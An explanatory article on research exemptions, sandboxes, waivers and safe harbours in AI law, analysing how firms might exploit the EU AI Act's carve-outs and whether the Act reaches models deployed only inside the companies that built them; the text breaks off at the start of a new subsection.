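# Research exemptions and regulatory sandboxes in AI law: what they achieve and how they are abused

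## Kinds of exemption and the ways they are abused

Most laws on artificial intelligence contain a carve-out, a provision that exempts some people or activities from a rule. For instance, a university laboratory may train a model without the paperwork that a vendor must complete, or a regulator may let a company try a product on real customers before the product meets every requirement. Legislators write such provisions so that rules for commercial products do not stifle research or small firms. The worry is that companies use the same provisions to escape rules that legislators meant for them.

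Many of the examples come from the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that two events normally bring an AI product under the Act. One is placing on the market, the first supply of the product to others in the EU. The other is putting into service, the product's first use for its intended purpose. Much activity happens before or outside these events, including real-world testing and internal deployment. Real-world testing means trying a system on actual people or in actual settings before it reaches the market. Internal deployment means that only the organisation that developed a model uses it.

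*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the Act can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Firms therefore have good reason to avoid the Act's requirements, and equally good reason to do so through the exemptions it provides.

### What triggers a carve-out

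| Carve-out | Trigger | Who decides that it applies, and when | What it lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research exemption | The purpose of the work, usually scientific research and development | The developer, before starting; a regulator or court may disagree later | The duty |
| Size threshold | A figure for computing power, cost, revenue or staff | The legislature draws the line; the firm measures itself against it in advance | The duty, or the heavier part of it |
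| Regulatory sandbox | Admission to a time-limited scheme in which a regulator supervises the testing of a new product | Usually the regulator, before testing starts | The duty, the fine or nothing, depending on the scheme |
| Waiver | A decision that a named legal requirement will not apply to a named party for a set time | The authority, before the act | The duty |
| No-action letter | A statement by agency staff that they will not recommend enforcement against described conduct if stated conditions hold | The staff, usually before the act | The prospect of enforcement by that agency |
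| Safe harbour | Good faith within set limits | A regulator or court, usually after the act | The fine, civil liability or both, depending on the text |

The last column matters because a firm that has no duty breaks no law, while a firm that is only spared the fine may still have broken the law, and the people it harmed may still sue. The EU's AI sandboxes spare firms only the fine. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, participants who keep to the agreed plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith face no administrative fines, but they remain liable for damage to third parties.

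Firms decide for themselves whether they qualify for a research exemption or fall below a size threshold. They don't have to apply, and the regulator may never learn of the decision. The research exemption depends on a project's purpose, which outsiders cannot observe and which can change partway through. Whether a project qualifies is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because the exemption can cover dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Size thresholds in AI law are often set in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act uses 10^25 operations as its marker for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and are therefore subject to extra duties.

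Sandboxes are harder to define. The idea spread from British financial regulation in 2016 to more than 70 jurisdictions by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), and changed as it spread. The *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, describes the usual version as a temporary waiver or other flexibility that lets firms test a product under fewer constraints. Its surest legal basis is an "experimentation clause", a provision that expressly permits temporary exemptions. The sandboxes under the EU's AI Act mostly give firms advice. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) distinguishes them from schemes that relax rules while a regulator works out a new regime, because the AI Act's regime already exists and the difficulty is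 applying it.

Some sandboxes do not require permission. Australia's original financial technology sandbox let a qualifying firm start testing once it had notified the regulator, without waiting for approval. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, report the view that this was closer to a "class waiver", a waiver for everyone who fits a description. The questions in the table are therefore a better guide to how a scheme works than its name.

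For waivers, the fullest official guidance in the United States comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) covers only relief that an agency gives in advance. An agency that learns of a violation and then decides not to pursue it is doing something else, because the firm had no assurance when it acted. (ACUS reserves the word "waiver" for cases where Congress expressly authorised the relief; most writers are looser.)

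A no-action letter falls between the two. It gives the firm assurance in advance, but only about what officials will do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *No Action Letters* describes one version. A firm that is unsure whether a plan would break securities law sets out the facts, and the staff may reply that they would not recommend enforcement on those facts, though they reserve the right to change their minds. Other firms in substantially similar circumstances can sometimes rely on the letter.

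Safe harbours often serve people who cannot ask permission first. A researcher who probes a company's system for flaws may have no agency to apply to and no wish to alert the company. The protection then depends on how someone else later judges the researcher's conduct.

### The argument for a carve-out

The case for releasing anyone from a generally good rule rests on four premises:

1. The rule burdens valuable work.
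2. Relief lets work happen that otherwise would not.
3. The released work carries little risk.
4. Someone can police the boundary.

An economic model of small-business exemptions helps to show how they fit together. Regulation has fixed costs, such as finding out what the law requires, which weigh most heavily on small firms. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, writes the cost of regulating a firm as F + a × size, where F is the fixed cost and a is the extra cost per unit of size. The benefit of regulating it is b × size, because a larger firm can do more harm. Cost exceeds benefit, and an exemption makes sense, whenever

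size < F / (b − a).

Suppose the fixed cost F is €200,000 and each user adds €1 of cost and €3 of benefit from regulation. The cut-off is then 100,000 users. Bradford shows that a cut-off exists even if the lines are curved, as long as the rule has fixed costs and does more good than harm at larger sizes.

But the exemption also has costs. The regulator must police it as well as the rule, firms must work out whether they qualify, and some will restructure so that they do. If these costs come to €50,000 per exempt firm in the example, the cut-off falls to 75,000 users. At €200,000 it falls to zero, so no firm should be exempt. The fourth premise is therefore a matter of degree in the model, and an exemption that is expensive to police should cover fewer firms.

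Bradford also argues that a small firm should not be exempted from a rule just because the rule would close it. If regulating the firm does more good than harm, closure is the efficient result. The claim that relief makes new work possible needs similar scrutiny, because a laboratory that would have complied and run its experiment anyway is only spared the burden of compliance. This premise is probably the hardest to check, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the relief.

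Exempting projects on the assumption that they are low-risk can make that assumption false. Kaplow points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because they are exempt and partly because the exemption draws harmful activity to them. The safety of small or experimental projects before an exemption existed is therefore weak evidence that they will be safe afterwards.

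The kinds of exemption depend on the four premises to different degrees. A size threshold is easy to check if the measure is clear, so most of the doubt is about whether size tracks risk. With a research exemption, the doubt is about whether it can be policed, because whether it applies depends on people's intentions. In a sandbox, the regulator supervises the risky work directly, which helps with both problems. But sandboxes take up the regulator's time and admit few firms, so their defenders have to show that the work needed the help.

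### Forms of abuse

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing what to do, what to call it or where to do it so that the lightest available rules apply. It takes several forms in AI law.

The crudest abuse is to falsely label a firm's commercial work as research. Yew and colleagues give two precedents from outside AI. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling limits, an example they take from the security writer Bruce Schneier. In US patent law, several defendants claimed an exemption for experimental use to cover work that brought in revenue, but their claims failed.

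Drift is subtler, because the research label is accurate at first. A team builds a dataset or model for research, and it is later used in a product without anyone checking it against the rules for products. Often the same people do both research and product work. Managers may know that some of the research will end up in products and prefer not to ask.

A firm can get around a threshold by dividing a project among subsidiaries, or by spreading a training run over so many machines that the total compute is hard to add up. It can also distil a large model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it, and release only the smaller one. Yew and colleagues note that such models can perform nearly as well as their peers on the relevant tests.

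The remaining forms of abuse need some help from officials. A firm may choose the most lenient supervisor, and governments that compete for investment have a motive to be lenient. Critics of sandboxes call this a "race to the bottom". The EU has created the conditions for it by requiring every member state to have an AI sandbox, alone or jointly, by 2 August 2027. It has also tried to limit the danger by requiring the European Commission to set common principles for the sandboxes "to avoid fragmentation", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

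Agencies can make temporary relief permanent by renewing it repeatedly. ACUS advises agencies to announce how long each waiver lasts and to consider revising the rule once they have approved many similar waivers. The advice is mild, since it allows a waiver to be indefinite as long as the agency says so.

Finally, relief for one firm can give it a privilege over its competitors. Knight and Mitchell think this follows from the design of a sandbox, because it must offer something valuable to attract firms and offers it only to those it admits. Entry tests that reward novelty make this worse, because a second firm with the same good idea may fail them. Knight and Mitchell present this as a risk and concede that data on how often it happens are scarce.

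### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

Unlike evasion, avoidance is legal, and much of it is harmless. For example, a company that drops a dangerous feature to escape a duty has done what the legislature hoped. Yew and colleagues use an existing legal term, "avoision", for the difficult cases between evasion and avoidance. To meet their tests, conduct must comply with the letter of the law, go against its intent, and make economic sense for the firm.

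They then sort avoision under the AI Act into tiers, according to how far into the law the firm has come:

- Scope: the firm arranges matters so that the Act does not apply at all. It might place a human between an AI system and the customer, then argue that the human made the decision.
- Exemptions: the firm fits itself into a release such as the one for research or for open-source software. It might do genuine research but publish nothing useful, and use the work to collect patents and keep talent away from rivals.
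- Categories: the firm accepts that the Act applies but aims for a lighter class of duties, for instance by keeping a model's training compute below 10^25.

The tiers are useful because they distinguish between practices that are all called "loopholes". Strictly speaking, a false research label belongs in none of them, because a firm whose work was never research never met the condition and has evaded the law. Splitting a training run may be avoision or evasion, depending on the law's counting rules. The tiers are less useful for classifying lenient supervision and endless renewals, where the official who grants the relief shares the responsibility.

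The weak point in Yew and colleagues' account is the test of intent. The AI Act aims both to promote innovation and to protect people, and a firm that saves money by calling its work research can usually claim to be promoting innovation. Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that they found little documented avoision of the Act, which was still new, and that they argue largely from other fields of law. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act, and some of the manoeuvres may fail when they do.

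### One model, six carve-outs

Marlow, a fictional company, trains a model to predict which antibiotic will work against a patient's infection. The work is dual-use because knowing which mutations make bacteria resistant to a drug helps doctors but could also help someone make an infection harder to treat. The laws in this example are also fictional.

Marlow begins by training the model for a scientific paper and relies on the research exemption without asking anyone's permission. If it has already signed a sales contract with a hospital, the research label is false. If it has no plan to sell the model but moves it into a product a year later without a new legal check, the research has drifted into commercial use.

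The country's AI law also has a size threshold and covers only models trained with more than 10^24 operations. Marlow's first model took 3 × 10^23. Its successor needs 1.6 × 10^24, so two subsidiaries each train half of it with 8 × 10^23 operations, and Marlow merges the results. If the law counts all the compute behind the final model, Marlow has exceeded the threshold and evaded the law. If each run counts separately, Marlow has complied with the law's wording but defeated its purpose.

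Marlow then moves to real-world testing in two hospitals. Its own regulator wants a doctor to check every recommendation, so the company joins a sandbox across the border, where the regulator asks for less. Marlow faces no fines for twelve months if it keeps to the plan, but a patient who receives the wrong drug can still sue. A rival with a similar product applies a month later, and the regulator rejects the application because the product isn't novel enough.

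A separate rule requires a doctor's signature on every prescription. The health ministry grants Marlow a one-year waiver, then renews it four times without looking at the results, which in effect repeals the rule for that one company.

Marlow also wants to advertise the model's accuracy but is unsure whether consumer law allows it. Agency staff send Marlow a no-action letter on the condition that the figures come from a published trial. When Marlow updates the model and advertises new figures that no trial supports, the letter no longer covers its advertising.

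Last, Marlow's engineers probe a hospital's records software for security holes, keeping a copy of the patient records, and report what they find to the software's maker, who threatens to sue. The engineers invoke a safe harbour for good-faith security testing. Months after the event, a court has to decide whether they qualify, and it will ask why they kept the records.

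## Exemptions for scientific research in AI law

The EU's AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) covers systems and models that exist only for scientific research. Article 2(8) covers work on any system or model, commercial or not, before it reaches the market. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls them the "scientific-use" and "development-phase" exemptions. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, changed other parts of Article 2 but did not change these exemptions (official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database).

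### The wording of the two provisions

Article 2(6), which Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in its current form, takes AI systems and models out of the Act if someone "specifically developed" them and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Each part of the wording matters:

- "Specifically developed" concerns the reason for building the system.
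- "Put into service" concerns its first use. A laboratory that builds a system for itself puts it into service by starting to use it, so this condition applies even if the system never leaves the building.
- "Sole purpose" rules out mixed motives. A hospital cannot run one system for both a study and routine diagnosis and still claim the exemption.
- The exemption extends to the system's output, such as the predictions that a research team collects for a paper.

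Article 2(8) exempts an activity, not a system. It covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, even if the aim is entirely commercial. A company may spend years developing a diagnostic product under this exemption, and the Act's duties begin when it supplies the product to a hospital. Other EU law, such as data protection law, applies throughout.

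Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing. A developer who wants to try a high-risk system on actual patients has to join a sandbox or follow the Act's separate rules for such tests, which involve a written plan, the patients' consent and approval from the authorities. ("High-risk" is the Act's category for uses such as medical devices, hiring, education and policing, and it carries the heaviest duties short of a ban.)

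The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, but it doesn't define "real-world conditions", so it isn't always obvious which tests qualify. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a device in a hospital room that records consultations and sends them to the developer, whose model then makes predictions that no doctor sees. They conclude that running a diagnostic system silently on real patients may well count as real-world testing, but that checking the data link would not. That seems the better reading, because the diagnostic system is already doing the job it was built for. The harm from a silent test is mostly to privacy, though, and data protection law covers that under either reading.

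Recital 25 explains the purpose of both provisions. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the binding text. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, the recital confirms that the Act does not apply to product-oriented research until the product reaches the market, after which the duties apply in full. It adds that a system does not become exempt merely because someone uses it for research. It also says researchers should follow recognised ethical standards, but it does not make any authority responsible for checking that they do.

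The Act's definition of a general-purpose model already excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, Wernick and Meding (2026) think that general-purpose models probably have their own exemptions and that it is uncertain how far Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply to them, even though both provisions mention "AI models".

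### When the purpose changes

Whether Article 2(6) applies depends on both why a system was built and why it is used, so there are four possible cases. The table follows the analysis by Meszaros and colleagues and includes some of their medical examples.

| | Used only for scientific research | Used for something else |
|---|---|---|
| Developed only for scientific research | Exempt. A university builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in laboratory studies. | Not exempt. The university lets a hospital diagnose patients with the same system. |
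| Developed for something else | **Unclear** if the developers changed course. They began a melanoma detector for patients, then finished it as a research tool and used it only for that. Not exempt if a university bought a finished commercial product for its research. | Not exempt. A company builds a system to diagnose lung cancer and a hospital uses it in routine care. |

If the exemption is read literally, the melanoma detector does not qualify, because its developers did not build it solely for research from start to finish. Meszaros and colleagues find this result illogical, since the detector is used in exactly the same way as the exempt system above it. A sensible solution would be to judge the purpose of development when the system is finished. Article 2(8) already exempts the earlier development work, so the change of plan would not leave unregulated any work that the Act meant to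 regulate.

Failing the test may also have little practical effect in this case. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and a detector offered only for research is no longer intended for diagnosis. Its makers could therefore have few duties even if the exemption did not apply.

The opposite change, from research to commercial use, is more common and more important. The system clearly loses the exemption for its new use, but the Act does not settle what happens to the work already done. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether someone must then check a trained model back to its origin, which they call practically impossible. A team that kept no records of its training data because it had no duty to may be unable to produce the documents required for a high-risk product.

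### Whether the exemption invites arbitrage

The legal scholar Liane Colonna raised the best-known objection in *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), which asked, before the Act was final, whether the exemption was a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage. EU law has no settled definition of "scientific research", and universities and companies do much of their research together, so a company could present commercial work as science. Yew and colleagues rely on her for the point that Article 2(6) does not clearly exclude commercial research and development.

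Meszaros and colleagues confirm that the EU's data protection and copyright laws also have research exemptions and also define "scientific research" loosely. They add that some public bodies fund only projects that include a private partner, and that others require researchers to share their results with industry. Corporate laboratories can qualify for research exemptions too. According to Wernick and Meding, commentators accept that some work at a unit such as Google Health could count as scientific research.

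It is less clear what a company would gain from a false research label. Article 2(8) already exempts the work of developing a product, so the company doesn't need the label at that stage. The label doesn't help once the product is on sale either, because a product that hospitals buy does not have research as its sole purpose. This leaves a fairly narrow range of cases in which a false label would help.

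The most serious possible abuse is testing on the public under the research exemption. Article 2(8) expressly keeps real-world testing under the Act, but Article 2(6) has no such limit. Suppose a company wants to try an exam-grading system on real pupils. If it admits that the system is a future product, it must follow the rules for real-world testing. If it describes the trial as a study of how pupils respond to automated grading, it can claim that the whole system is outside the Act. Yew and colleagues quote an earlier criticism that firms could pass off deployment as "in-the-wild" experiments. The company's plan to sell the system would defeat the claim, but someone would have to discover the plan and prove it. A company could also claim the exemption for models it built and uses internally, where there may be no sale to expose the real purpose.

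Meszaros and colleagues describe further hypothetical schemes. A developer might feed live patient data into what it calls a simulation. It might split a diagnostic platform into three systems, submit one for approved real-world testing and keep the other two officially in the laboratory while they learn from the results. Or a Belgian company might collect data in Belgium and hire an Indian firm to test the model on patients in India. Meszaros and colleagues think these schemes would probably fail because the Act applies whenever a system affects people in the EU. That reasoning covers the first two schemes if the patients are in the EU, but it does little about the third, where the people at risk are in India.

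Colonna's concern therefore seems justified for trials on people but overstated for ordinary product development. The lack of documented cases so far is weak evidence either way, because companies claim the exemption in private.

One proposed remedy is to make openness a condition of the exemption. Yew and colleagues quote Colonna's view that it would be "inequitable" for organisations to claim the exemption without making their results public. But Article 2(6) does not require publication. A company that keeps its research secret is fairly safe legally, while an academic who publishes a model may be taking a legal risk.

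### Whether the exemption protects academics

Wernick and Meding argue that the exemption protects too little. Their paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, and is addressed to the researchers who publish there. The argument runs as follows:

1. Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but does not mention placing it on the market.
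2. Article 2(8) stops applying once the system is on the market.
3. Placing on the market can be free of charge. It only has to happen "in the course of a commercial activity".
4. Researchers routinely upload models and code to public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where people in the EU can download them.
5. An upload may therefore count as placing on the market, which would make the researcher a "provider" with the same duties as a company.

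For a high-risk system, those duties include managing risks throughout the system's life, documenting the training data, and testing for accuracy and security. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million. Few doctoral students have compliance staff to help them meet these requirements. Meanwhile, the major conferences encourage authors to release their models and code so that others can check the results, and ICML's ethics rules require authors to comply with the Act.

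The first step is disputable. Meszaros and colleagues read Article 2(6) as also covering systems placed on the market solely for research. Wernick and Meding's reading is closer to the literal text, but Recital 25 refers to respect for the freedom of science, and it would be odd to protect an experiment and then penalise the usual way of reporting it. The exemption also applies to the system itself, so a system that a laboratory has already put into service for research is arguably outside the Act before anyone uploads it. But an author who lets anyone download a system for any use will struggle to show that research is still its sole purpose.

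The argument depends mostly on the third step. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guide to EU product law, defines "commercial activity" case by case, based on how regularly someone supplies products, what the products are and what the supplier intends. Non-profit bodies can engage in commercial activity, but occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count. An academic who uploads one model with a paper looks more like a hobbyist than a vendor.

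Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial" must have a wider meaning in the AI Act, covering professional activity in general. They argue that many high-risk uses are in policing, migration and other public services, and that a narrow meaning would let public bodies escape the Act. This reply is not very convincing, because a police force that builds a system for its own use puts it into service, which does not depend on commercial activity. The Act can therefore cover public bodies without treating a university's free upload as commercial.

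Even if an upload does count, the Act imposes few duties on most research models. Duties apply only if the author has released a prohibited or high-risk system, a general-purpose model, or a system with special transparency duties, such as a chatbot. The high-risk duties do not begin until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Wernick and Meding themselves say that regulators are unlikely to prioritise research organisations.

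University lawyers who cannot tell whether a release is lawful will tend to advise against it, even if no regulator would ever act. Wernick and Meding put the probability that the AI Act affects research above 50%, mainly by analogy with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which created difficulties for medical research that took years to become apparent. Bizzaro and Napolitano make the same comparison and call the GDPR's research provisions "more formalistic than effective". The analogy is limited because the GDPR keeps researchers under the law and relaxes some of its rules in return for safeguards, whereas a system that meets Article 2(6) is exempt from the AI Act entirely. Academics who clearly qualify for the exemption are therefore better off under the AI Act than under the GDPR, but it is hard to know who clearly qualifies.

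The exemption also does little to help people who study other companies' products. A laboratory that buys a banned emotion-recognition system to find out how it fails did not develop the system for research, so Article 2(6) probably does not apply. Wernick and Meding warn that the laboratory could be liable for using it. This is awkward for safety research because the systems that most need outside examination are often other people's commercial products.

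### How far open-source release helps

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to special transparency duties. The Act mainly regulates systems in those three categories, so academics who release their systems openly gain little from the exemption.

Article 53(2) gives partial relief to general-purpose models that don't pose systemic risk. To qualify, according to Yew and colleagues, the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and information about its architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

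These conditions can conflict with the research exemption. An academic who wants to show that a model is only for science might release it under a research-only licence, but according to Wernick and Meding, the model then no longer counts as open source under the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models. Under a fully open licence, anyone can build a product on the model, which undermines the claim that it is only for research. The guidelines are not binding, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes, but the Commission uses them to guide enforcement.

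Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers publish the bare model without a user interface. The high-risk duties apply to systems, and a demonstration website would probably turn the model into one. They also suggest stating clearly that the release is for research, because the provider's stated purpose affects whether a system is high-risk. This statement won't help if the dangers of wider use are obvious, and nobody knows how much weight a court would give it.

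Companies could also exploit these arrangements. Yew and colleagues describe "open-washing", in which a firm claims the benefits of openness but withholds documentation or releases a model that few others can afford to run. A broad exemption for anything on a public repository would make this easier, which is a good reason to limit any new protection for academic publication to non-commercial releases that accompany a paper. Wernick and Meding likewise want to ease the rules for academics without letting companies escape their duties.

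The European Commission can settle some of this without new legislation. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which predates the Omnibus, it promised to prioritise guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8). The request for this guidance came especially from people working on medicines and medical devices, whose main concern is where development ends. Guidance for them might not clarify for machine-learning researchers whether uploading a model counts as placing it on the market.

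### Testing the institution or the audience instead

Other legislatures have at least partly avoided basing exemptions on purpose. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful models and exempts accredited colleges and universities. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated amendments, the exemption applied "to the extent that" they were engaging in academic research. The exemption therefore depends first on who is doing the work, which anyone can check against a list of accredited institutions, and then on whether it is academic research.

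Limiting the exemption to accredited universities makes it harder for a company to claim it falsely, but also excludes many serious researchers, such as non-profit safety laboratories and independent scientists. Joint projects are also awkward, because the exemption covers the university but not its corporate partner, even if both are training the same model. Under the June 2025 text, a buyer that acquired all the rights to a model became responsible for it, which dealt with one way a model can leave exempt research. For now the exemption has little practical effect, because the Act's size thresholds already leave out almost every university.

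China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to organisations that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes research and educational institutions that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. It also excludes companies and industry associations on the same terms, so it is broader than a research exemption. A company can develop a model for any purpose, and use it commercially within its own business, without falling under the measures, as long as it does not offer a generative AI service to the public.

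The table compares the three tests in five situations. It ignores size thresholds and the other laws that might apply.

| Situation | Purpose test (EU, Article 2(6)) | Institution test (New York) | Public-service test (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university studies its own model in its laboratory | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| A company's research laboratory does the same study | Exempt if research is the sole purpose | Not exempt | Exempt |
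| A non-profit laboratory does the same study | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| A university puts a chatbot online for anyone to try, as part of a study | Disputed | Exempt if the study is academic research | Not exempt |
| A company uses its own model to choose which job applicants to interview | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |

The purpose test best fits the aim of protecting science, but it is the only one of the three that relies on companies to be honest about their motives. The public-service test is easier to apply because a service open to the public is visible, but it exempts the hiring system, which could harm thousands of applicants who never use the model themselves. The institution test exempts the smallest amount of commercial activity, but it excludes most AI safety researchers outside universities.

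A legislature could exempt universities and registered non-profit laboratories automatically, and let companies claim the exemption if they file a short description of the project and its commercial partners. Meszaros and colleagues similarly propose transparency requirements for research that involves private firms. Filing would take a genuine research team little effort, and it would give the regulator a dated statement of purpose to compare with what the company did later.

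Dual-use research passes all three tests as long as it stays in a university laboratory, because none of them depends on how dangerous the work is.

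## Models used only inside the company that built them

An AI company can withhold its most capable model from customers, use it to build the next one, and describe the work as research. The EU's AI Act does not mention such internal deployment by name, and it is still unclear whether the Act applies.

The question has become more urgent because AI now does much of the research at leading developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, finish the research tasks that staff give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may be because staff got better at choosing which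 tasks to delegate. The agents' performance also varies by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the running of finished models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the same trend at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the analysis.

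### Four ways to bring internal use under the Act

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is the most detailed legal analysis. Pistillo finds four readings of Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, under which the Act could cover internal deployment.

| Reading | Whom Article 2(1) covers | How it reaches internal use | Limit |
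|---|---|---|---|
| Own use | Providers "putting into service" AI systems | The definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union" | The meaning of "in the Union" is unsettled |
| Market | Providers "placing on the market" AI systems | Supply "in the course of a commercial activity" could include supply to the company's own staff | It strains the ordinary meaning of "market" |
| User | "Deployers" based in the EU | A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority | It misses users outside the EU |
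| Output | Providers and deployers outside the EU whose system's output "is used in the Union" | Staff in California send the system's results to colleagues in Paris | The company can keep the results out of the EU |

The own-use reading is the strongest because the definition mentions own use. Other EU law gives some support to the market reading, in one case by defining commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. But Pistillo concedes that this reading would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

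All four readings require some link to the EU, so an American company might avoid them by keeping its internal system and the results away from European staff. It is less clear what happens if the system writes some of the code for a product that the company later sells in Europe. If that code counts as output used in the EU, the company could avoid all four readings only by staying out of the European market.

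Bringing an internal *system* under the Act would achieve little by itself, because the Act imposes few duties for most systems unless they are high-risk, and AI research is not on its list of high-risk uses. The relevant duties fall on providers of general-purpose *models* with systemic risk, who must test the models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. But Article 2(1) covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place them on the market.

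### Whether an unreleased model can be "on the market"

A company can therefore argue that a general-purpose model is outside the Act until someone else can use it. The exclusion for research and prototyping in the Act's definition of such models supports this argument.

Pistillo's main reply relies on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model needs access to code, computers and data to do much research, and adding these turns it into a system. An internal research agent would therefore bring its underlying model under the Act on the first day staff used it. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would cover a company's weaker internal systems but miss the general-purpose models most likely to pose systemic risks.

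Recital 97 of the EU AI Act lifts the duties for models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reads the two sentences together as denying the exception to any model with systemic risk. On that reading, few frontier models could qualify.

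The weakness of this argument is that it rests on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market even if nobody outside the company can obtain it. Pistillo dismisses Recital 109, which would excuse people who merely "use" general-purpose models for scientific research, on the grounds that recitals cannot depart from the binding articles. A company could say the same of Recital 97. Pistillo can answer that Recital 97 only explains a term in the articles, whereas Recital 109 contradicts one. That answer is reasonable, but relying on Recital 97 still seems to be the step in the memorandum that a court is most likely to reject.

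The European Commission's later guidance leaves companies another argument. According to its *General FAQ* on the 2025 guidelines, placing on the market includes use in internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A company could argue that its agents are helpful but not essential, though this becomes less convincing as the agents do more. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff told the company's researchers that Codex, its coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex is already a commercial product, so its status is not in doubt, but an unreleased model that played the same part would be hard to call inessential.

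### The two research exemptions

Even if the Act generally covers internal deployment, a company could invoke the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6). Pistillo counters that the Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and that work on a company's next model is usually product-oriented.

The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Work to develop a product or scale up its manufacture belongs in a separate category. Pistillo extracts two tests from this, scale and purpose, and applies them to AI:

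- Scientific research would include "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault. It would also include models built for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers. OpenAI, for instance, trained models similar to the outdated GPT-2 but with most of their weights forced to zero, which made the computations easier to follow.
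- Product-oriented research would include finding better training methods to fix flaws in current systems, or making the company's chips run more efficiently.

The analogy is useful but far from conclusive. Some pure science is enormous, and Pistillo gives the Large Hadron Collider as an example. The EU's data protection law also counts against the analogy, since it has no test of scale and treats "technological development" and privately funded work as scientific research. Without a test of scale, the distinction depends on purpose alone, but a general discovery about how networks learn can end up in the company's next product.

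Article 2(8) exempts the development phase. A company that uses model A to build model B could therefore argue that everything A does is development work on B and is exempt until B's release. Pistillo reads the exemption as protecting work on a system before that system's own first use. On that reading, the company's work on B would remain exempt, but A would not be, because it is already in service.

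This seems right, although it leaves unclear when a model enters service. Staff can try out a model while it is still in training, and at some point they stop testing it and start relying on it. Pistillo also leaves open whether Article 2(8) covers every stage of training or only some.

Pistillo then reconciles the provisions by assigning them to different stages. The Act does not apply while a company builds a system. It begins to apply at first use, inside or outside the company, unless the system exists only for science. The underlying general-purpose model comes under the Act when the company puts the system into service or markets the model separately. This reading leaves no provision redundant, which counts in its favour, but Pistillo presents it as arguable, not as settled law. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume a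 model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

### Three uses of an unreleased model

"Sole purpose of scientific research and development" is easiest to test on a company with a powerful general-purpose model that it has never released.

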